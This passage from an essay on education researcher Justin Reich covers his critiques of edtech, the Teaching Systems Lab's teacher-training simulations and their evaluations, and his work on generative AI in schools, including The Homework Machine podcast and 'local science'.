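Reich calls schools' tendency to use new technology in familiar ways "the curse of the familiar". Quizlet, an online flashcard tool, spread widely because everyone knows how to use flashcards, but few experts would say that a shortage of them is schools' main problem. Less familiar tools tend to confuse people. Reich thinks Desmos, a free graphing calculator, has handled this problem better than most, because teachers recognise it and can then use it for new kinds of lesson. Dan Meyer, its chief academic officer, shows students a video of a hose filling a six-sided tank and stops it early. The students work out which measurements they need, predict how long the tank will take to fill, and watch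 the rest to see who came closest. Meyer and other teachers share such lessons at maths conferences, and Reich considers this work as important as the software. In a 2024 lecture, available from MIT OpenCourseWare, Reich told students that the research evidence for this strategy is "not great".

Reich's evidence for the edtech Matthew effect includes his own wiki and MOOC studies and national surveys of American students from 1996 and 2011. In both surveys, Black students and poor students were more likely than others to use computers for maths drills, and the figures barely changed in 15 years. He also describes a study of three San Francisco Bay Area schools with similar equipment. Staff at a mostly white private school encouraged students to play around with technology, while those at a mostly Asian American school saw such play as a threat to learning and those at a mostly Latino school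 considered it irrelevant. The study shows how students with similar equipment can get different opportunities, though three schools are too few to establish a national pattern.

Large courses depend on automatic marking, which works well for calculations and computer programs. In 2020 Reich said that software was poor at judging writing or reasoning from evidence, so courses tended to test tasks that computers could already do and that workers would need least. The book calls this "the trap of routine assessment". This part of the book has dated most. By November 2023 Reich was putting his own assignments into ChatGPT and finding that it did much of the thinking he had wanted from students.

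The last dilemma concerns data and experiments. Amazon can test whether a red or blue button sells more books, and its customers can shop elsewhere, but children have to attend school and use the software their teachers assign. Experiments could improve that software, but they require a lot of data about children, who may come to regard surveillance as normal. In an interview with Project Information Literacy (2020), Reich argued that teachers already vary their lessons every day without reliably learning which version is better, so it makes little sense to let pupils opt out of studies that compare versions systematically. He wants families and teachers to publicly debate the rules. His argument is convincing for a comparison of two worksheets, but less so when a company keeps detailed records for years.

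### *Iterate*

Reich's next book, *Iterate* (2023), is about how schools can improve without a breakthrough. In MIT News' *The secret to good schools*, he says they get better by doing "100 things a little more right each time". He advises a school to choose something every teacher can imagine doing and the staff can work on for two to five years, such as helping students analyse evidence. He considers "21st-century skills" too broad, although his wiki study had tried to score opportunities to develop them. He recommends that staff then make small changes, look at the results and try again, and that they settle disagreements by testing ideas instead of debating until everyone agrees.

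The suggestions he gave Young could make up one such cycle. For example, a history teacher with a new exercise on using evidence could try it on colleagues for 10 or 15 minutes at a faculty meeting, then rewrite the instructions that confused them. Next, a few students could come to lunch, preview the next unit and start its final assignment early. The teacher would check their work for signs of improvement she had chosen beforehand, revise the exercise and teach it to the class. If the students' work improved, other teachers could see the evidence and try the exercise themselves.

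A cycle like this works well for finding confusing instructions but not for measuring learning. If the teacher compared the average scores of two classes of 25, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.28 standard deviations, even if the classes were random samples. That is larger than the best result in the algebra trial, and Reich expects most improvements to be small, so schools still need large trials for some decisions.

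Reich's case for teachers learning from one another has a similar limit. He notes that teachers name other teachers as the main influence on their practice. School leaders can infer from this how a new method is likely to spread, but not whether it is any good. When Young raised the example of whole-language reading instruction, which critics say held children back, Reich answered that teachers should look for evidence in students' work.

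### Objections to the argument

Shauntel Garvey, a co-founder of the edtech investment firm Reach Capital, challenged Reich on venture capital in the conversation that Stanford Digital Education published. He had written that venture capital firms' incentives make them care more about returns than about improving education. Garvey accepted that incentives might be a problem, but objected that investors differ and that her firm cares about educational impact. Reach had invested in Desmos, one of Reich's own examples of good edtech. Reich replied that textbook publishers have the same problem, since they spend heavily on glossy covers, and that schools should demand evidence before they buy. Desmos shows that venture capital can support a good product, but one investment is little evidence about the industry. Desmos was also unusual in that testing companies and publishers paid for its calculator,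 so schools and students didn't have to.

Reich told Garvey that a few tools help weaker learners most, and that nobody understands how or why. In his 2024 lecture, he gave two examples, Carnegie Learning's software and ASSISTments, a maths tool. He also said one could "pretty much guarantee" that a new product would favour the affluent unless its makers focused on marginalised communities. That claim is too strong, because although the evidence makes the edtech Matthew effect likely, nobody can be sure which products will be exceptions until someone can explain the existing ones.

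The most detailed criticism came from Michael Horn, in *Effort to Debunk Education Technology Falters by Overstating Its Own Case*, a 2021 review in the journal *Education Next*. Horn was hardly neutral, as he had written *Disrupting Class* (2008), one of Reich's main targets, with Clayton Christensen and Curtis Johnson. They had predicted that half of high school courses would be online by 2019. Horn objects that Reich tested this by counting students at full-time virtual schools, although the prediction was that over 90% of online learning would happen in ordinary school buildings. If so, Reich used the wrong measure. But Horn's own figures, on how often teachers use edtech, don't measure courses either, and he admits that they hardly confirm the prediction.

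Horn also accuses Reich of citing evidence selectively about Teach to One, an adaptive maths program. Reich cited a trial that found no improvement on state tests, but not a second study that found significant gains on other tests in states that judged schools by students' growth. The omission matters because Reich himself tells schools to ask under what conditions a tool works. Horn adds that Reich offers no data for his proposals to make edtech fairer. Reich largely concedes this, since he told Project Information Literacy that evidence about solutions was sparse.

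Finally, Horn complains that the subtitle, *Why Technology Alone Can't Transform Education*, attacks a straw man. Few researchers believe technology alone can transform education, but Reich didn't invent the idea. Sugata Mitra won the 2013 TED Prize for proposing, in Reich's summary, that children with laptops and broadband could learn anything without schools.

### Predicting a new technology from old ones

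Reich likes to tell how Thomas Edison predicted in 1913 that film would replace textbooks within ten years, and in 1923 that it would take another twenty. Stories like this are a useful warning, but people remember them because the predictions failed, so they don't show how often enthusiasts are wrong. A sceptic can also choose a poor comparison.

The pandemic was a better test because Reich made predictions before he knew the results. In spring 2020 he expected wide gaps between richer and poorer students in remote learning, and he later said this had proved true. He also expected a fair number of professors to send students to existing MOOCs and meet them once a week for discussion. Most instead lectured by video, much as they had in person, so his own bet that people would use new technology in familiar ways held more strongly than he had expected.

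His method seems most reliable for predicting what schools will do, because timetables, exams and teachers' workloads change slowly. It is less reliable for predicting what software will be able to do, as the chapter on assessment shows. Jones (2024), in *Review of Failure to disrupt*, calls the book a retrospective, not a call to action, and asks what history could teach schools about policies on artificial intelligence. Reich advises looking for the part of a product that is really new and studying that. A school leader can use his account of past technologies to predict how teachers will first use a new tool, but will still have to test what the new part adds.

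## The move to MIT and the work of the Teaching Systems Lab

Reich was teaching at MIT well before he left Harvard. From about 2011 he worked in the Scheller Teacher Education Program, which helps MIT undergraduates become teachers. On 6 July 2015 he became a research scientist in MIT's Office of Digital Learning and executive director of its new PK12 Initiative, which covered schooling from pre-kindergarten through high school. Eric Klopfer, who directed the Scheller program, and Vijay Kumar, an associate dean, jointly led the initiative.

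eCampus News (2016) reported that MIT established the Teaching Systems Lab in spring 2015 with a $10 million gift from the Woodrow Wilson Foundation. MIT News' *MIT and Woodrow Wilson National Fellowship Foundation collaborate to transform teaching* put the foundation's seed money for the PK12 Initiative at $9.9 million. Because the two sums are nearly the same, the lab probably grew out of the initiative.

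Reich joined the faculty two years later as an assistant professor, starting in the 2017–18 academic year, according to MIT Comparative Media Studies/Writing's *In Medias Res 2017* (2017). By then his lab belonged partly to CMS/W and partly to the Office of Digital Learning. He received tenure in 2024.

### The PK12 Initiative and the Woodrow Wilson Academy

When Reich announced his move, he said the initiative had two aims. The first was to make better use of MIT's more than 100 separate projects to help schools with science, technology, engineering and maths. Research led by Daniel Seaton had found that many people taking MIT's online courses were current or former teachers, which suggested that such courses could help MIT reach schools.

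The second aim was to support a new graduate school of education, the Woodrow Wilson Academy for Teaching and Learning. The foundation's president, Arthur Levine, a scholar and critic of American teacher training, told Education Week (2015) that even the top programmes were outdated. Trainees at his academy would qualify by showing they had the knowledge and skills to start teaching, with no credit hours or required class time. According to MIT Technology Review's *How Should We Teach the Teachers?*, MIT would incubate the academy for five years, but the academy would award its own master's degrees. Reich was to connect the two institutions and help the academy become a laboratory for teacher education.

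The academy stayed small. CAST (2019), an education non-profit that advised it, counted ten first-year fellows in February 2019, during what it called the academy's inaugural year. After two name changes, the academy closed in 2022 as the High Meadows Graduate School of Teaching and Learning. The Massachusetts Department of Higher Education's *High Meadows Graduate School of Teaching and Learning*, a page for former students, gives no reason. A school can teach well and still run short of money or applicants, so the closure doesn't show that the training was bad. The academy paid for early work on Teacher Moments, the simulation platform that became central to Reich's lab.

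### Rehearsing a difficult conversation

The lab starts from the observation that teachers often listen to and discuss ideas about teaching but rarely rehearse it. In *Measuring Equity Simulations*, an episode of the lab's podcast TeachLab, Reich compares teachers with people in other professions. Trainee social workers practise therapy on one another, and trainee clergy rehearse funeral speeches because their first funeral has to go well. A trainee teacher's first attempt may be in front of 27 children who have to learn to factor polynomials that day.

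The Teaching Systems Lab builds games and simulations, which it calls practice spaces, where teachers can try out a decision and then discuss it. Anyone can write a scenario for free in Teacher Moments, the lab's simulation platform. Reich is in the cast of Roster Justice, one of the lab's own scenarios.

The player is a computer science teacher who gets a class list a few weeks before school starts. Half the school's students are Black or Latino, but the class is mostly white and Asian, and mostly male. The player goes to see the principal, Mr. Hall, whom Reich plays in a series of short videos. Hall says he has someone else coming in a few minutes and asks what the problem is. The player speaks or types an answer, and the next video begins.

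Hall sympathises but asks for a quick fix because school opens in three weeks. After the player replies, he explains that the only introductory computer science class is in period five, which forces everyone in it to take algebra in period one. He refuses to change the timetable and offers a teaching assistant instead, which is tempting but would not change who is in the class. The player answers again, Hall thanks them, and the meeting ends. In the lab's online course, players then watched other teachers discuss their own responses to the same scenario.

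Hall's replies are the same whatever the player says. Joshua Littenberg-Tobias, a research scientist at the lab, defended this in a talk published by MIT Comparative Media Studies/Writing, saying that people in an argument often ignore each other anyway. He said he still felt a jolt each time he faced the principal. Fixed replies may be enough for practising composure, but they don't let a player find out whether a better argument would have changed Hall's mind. The lab was working on automatic feedback that would, for example, ask a player who had accepted the assistant whether this solved the original problem.

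### An evaluation with 963 educators

*Measuring Equity-Promoting Behaviors in Digital Teaching Simulations* (Littenberg-Tobias, Borneman and Reich, 2021) tested whether people's behaviour changed over four simulations in Becoming a More Equitable Educator, an open online course that the lab ran in spring 2020. Almost 8,000 people signed up, and the study included 963 of them.

The course encouraged teachers to think more about equity (giving each student what he or she needs) and less about equality (giving everyone the same). In one simulation, Jeremy's Journal, a friendly but easily distracted boy misses a class and comes back with a note from his mother, although school policy requires one from a doctor. Some players reminded Jeremy of the policy, while others asked how he was feeling or offered to help him catch up.

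The researchers had far too many answers to read, so they used a topic model, a program that finds words that tend to occur together. It separated answers containing "doctor", "absence" and "note" from answers containing "better" and "feel", although the researchers had not instructed it to look for these two responses. In a survey, the people who cited the policy also tended to favour equality.

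To measure change, the team took the quarter of participants whose survey answers most favoured equity before the course and calculated how much everyone else's answers in each simulation differed from this group's. The difference shrank over the four simulations, with an effect size of 1.08 standard deviations. Attitudes in the surveys shifted by 0.88 standard deviations, and teachers' own reports of their classroom practice shifted by 0.32.

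The smallest of these effects is the closest to actual teaching, and it relies on teachers' descriptions of themselves. The largest is hard to interpret. In the first simulation, even the participants with the lowest equity scores differed from the top group by only about four percentage points on an average topic. Each simulation also used a different scenario, so everyone may have answered the later ones more similarly. After several weeks, participants also knew which answers fit what the course taught. The researchers compared participants with one another, not with teachers who hadn't taken the course.

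In his talk, Littenberg-Tobias acknowledged two other limits. People who choose a course on equity probably care about it already, and nobody yet knew whether behaviour in a simulation predicted anything outside it. He hoped to pay teachers in five school districts to join a further study, which would link their answers to data about their students.

Another of the lab's simulations, Eliciting Learner Knowledge, gives trainee teachers practice in finding out what a student thinks. Two trainees chat by text for seven minutes. One plays a student who holds a particular idea, for example that freezing water creates more matter because ice takes up more room. The other tries to discover the idea without correcting it, and both then take a short true-or-false quiz on what the student believes.

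Thompson, Leonard and colleagues (2022), in *Eliciting Learner Knowledge*, studied 57 trainees in eight courses at six American universities. In an average conversation, the "teacher" asked almost five questions that probed the student's thinking and passed judgement on an answer about once. About 16% of trainees thought the aim was to lead the student to the right answer, a habit the exercise is meant to discourage. About 70% found the exercise very or somewhat authentic, but only half thought it reflected how well they could lead a discussion with real students. The study shows that the exercise can be used in an ordinary course and gets trainees to ask suitable questions, though their instructors had taught them questioning strategies beforehand. It did not measure whether trainees improved with practice, and it does not show that they become better teachers.

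### Online courses and the pandemic

Reich also made MOOCs for educators. He created Launching Innovation in Schools with Peter Senge of MIT's Sloan School of Management, and a second course, Design Thinking for Leading and Learning. According to MIT News' *Increasing equity through educational technology*, Microsoft funded the two courses with $650,000. Given what Reich had found at HarvardX, teachers are a sensible audience for MOOCs because nearly all teachers already have degrees. He argued that classrooms would become more active and collaborative only if teachers had far more, and better, opportunities to learn.

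When the pandemic began, Reich argued in an EdSurge article on 12 March 2020 for shutting schools down rather than simply moving them online. He later said that the main question for any school was how it would support its most struggling students. In September 2021 he advised schools that were reopening to start by asking teachers and students. The lab took much the same approach to AI.

### The Homework Machine

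By 2024 Reich and Jesse Dukes, a journalist and former senior podcast producer at the Chicago radio station WBEZ, were studying how schools used generative AI. The MIT Teaching Systems Lab says they spoke to more than 90 teachers and 30 students. The interviews became The Homework Machine, a seven-part podcast that started on 29 July 2025. Public radio stations also broadcast an hour-long version.

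Teachers spoke of excitement, fear, hurried attempts to respond and a good deal of plagiarism. Students talked about temptation and cases where it wasn't clear what counted as cheating. Other teachers described ways to use AI to support learning instead of replacing it. In Sounds Profitable's *New Podcast Series from MIT TeachLab “The Homework Machine” Explores the Impact* (2025), Dukes says that many schools still hadn't discussed which values should guide their decisions about AI.

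While this research was under way in 2024, Reich told MIT News that "of course AI is not transformative". Teachers were finding modest uses for it, but he said its main use in schools was doing students' homework, which was probably bad for learning overall. He suspected that teachers were adapting by having students write more in class. He thought the biggest problem in schools with the most disadvantaged students was chronic absence, which had little to do with AI.

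The interviews are good evidence that all these things were happening but, unlike Reich's random sample of wikis, they can't show how common each was. His claim that AI was "not transformative" depends on what one counts as transformation. If many students really had stopped doing their own homework, that would be a large change in schooling, even if their lessons looked much the same.

Reich sounded more worried by autumn 2025. In MIT News' *Helping K-12 schools navigate the complex world of AI*, he says it is "a serious problem" if students stop doing the exercises meant to teach them, and that teachers' concerns about AI are much broader than their concerns about earlier technologies. When Reich was a consultant, schools bought laptops and iPads and could decide when to hand them out. The lab calls generative AI an "arrival technology" because it appeared on students' phones without schools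 choosing to adopt it.

### A guidebook without best practices

The lab published *A Guide to AI in Schools: Perspectives for the Perplexed* that autumn, with contributions from more than 100 teachers and students. The book likens itself to a guide to aviation written in 1905, and says that nobody can yet tell schools how best to manage AI. Reich describes the book as a collection of hypotheses. Some of the practices in it will prove sound and others faulty, and he expects it to take a long time to find out which.

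His main reason for caution is what happened when schools taught students to judge websites. He told the story on Make It Mindful, a podcast for educators, about three years after the release of ChatGPT. For about 25 years, teachers, including Reich, gave students checklists of what to look for on a page, such as signs of credibility. Then researchers including Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew tested seventh graders, who all failed. The researchers made the test easier, and the students failed again. Stanford freshmen also failed, and even professional historians did not do very well.

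Professional fact-checkers were fast and accurate. They used what the researchers called lateral reading, leaving a page to read about it in other sources. The researchers could then turn parts of this method into lessons for children. Reich says that the first peer-reviewed paper with a robust account of how to teach web literacy came out in 2019, and that the old lessons had made students worse at the task.

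Reich thinks no one has yet worked out the expert method for using AI. On a visit to Google DeepMind in London, he asked every engineer he could find whether they knew how to teach a junior engineer to code with an AI assistant, and all of them said no. He concluded that a middle school computer science teacher who tried to teach this could only make something up, and that leaving AI out of the course was a defensible choice. Another defensible choice was to keep teaching the established material and let students play with AI alongside it, as a history teacher might discuss current events.

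The engineers' answers are informative because their employer has a lot of money at stake. But good engineers aren't necessarily good at explaining how to train beginners, and schools may sometimes work out how to teach a skill before companies do. Waiting also has a drawback that it didn't have with websites. Reich guesses that reliable advice on coding with AI could take three to 20 years, and by then students may be using very different tools.

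### "Local science"

Until better research on AI arrives, Reich wants teachers to run small experiments and share the results, as he did in *Iterate*. He calls this "local science". A biology teacher who has set the same lab report for years could let students use AI in a particular way, then compare the new reports with old ones. Reich says the teacher should tell the class that this is an experiment and that the advice may turn out to be wrong. The teacher should also check what students can do without AI afterwards, since it may only have made them look competent.

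The test without AI is essential, because otherwise the teacher would mostly be measuring how well the software writes lab reports. Even with that test, this year's students may differ from last year's. Reich's own example also shows how local science can fail. He says it wasn't obvious in his classroom that the website checklists didn't work. A teacher comparing students' answers would have had to know which websites were reliable, and most teachers had learned the same faulty method. Reich mentions that one small paper had already found problems with checklists in 1998, but it had little effect. Schools could have stopped using them much earlier if somebody had followed up that study and told teachers about it.

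Reich runs such experiments in his own university teaching. He has about 150 essays from earlier years, which he can compare with the ones his MIT students now write with AI. One student told him that revising an essay written with AI was much harder than revising one he had written himself, because he knew his own material better. Reich took this as a bad sign, since he considers revision essential to becoming a good writer. Another student, who was writing in a second language, would not have taken the course without permission to use AI. Both students are adults at a very selective university, so their experiences are weak evidence about what schools should do with 13-year-olds.

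Reich told Make It Mindful that if he could turn off AI for good, he probably would, mainly because he expects chatbots to damage young people's relationships with one another. He was not yet convinced that schools should keep AI out, and he hoped it might help with feedback on writing, which teachers struggle to provide in quantity. He also warned schools not to count on cheap consumer chatbots staying as they are, because investors will want their money back through higher prices or advertising.

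Just before ChatGPT came out in 2022, Reich was working on a project called Subtraction in Action, which encouraged exhausted schools to do fewer things. He has since spent three years telling them to deal with AI. He regrets adding to their work, but says teachers and students around the country told him the worst outcome would be for schools to take no collective action on AI. He doubts that AI will give teachers their time back, because when a task becomes more efficient, schools tend to do more of it.
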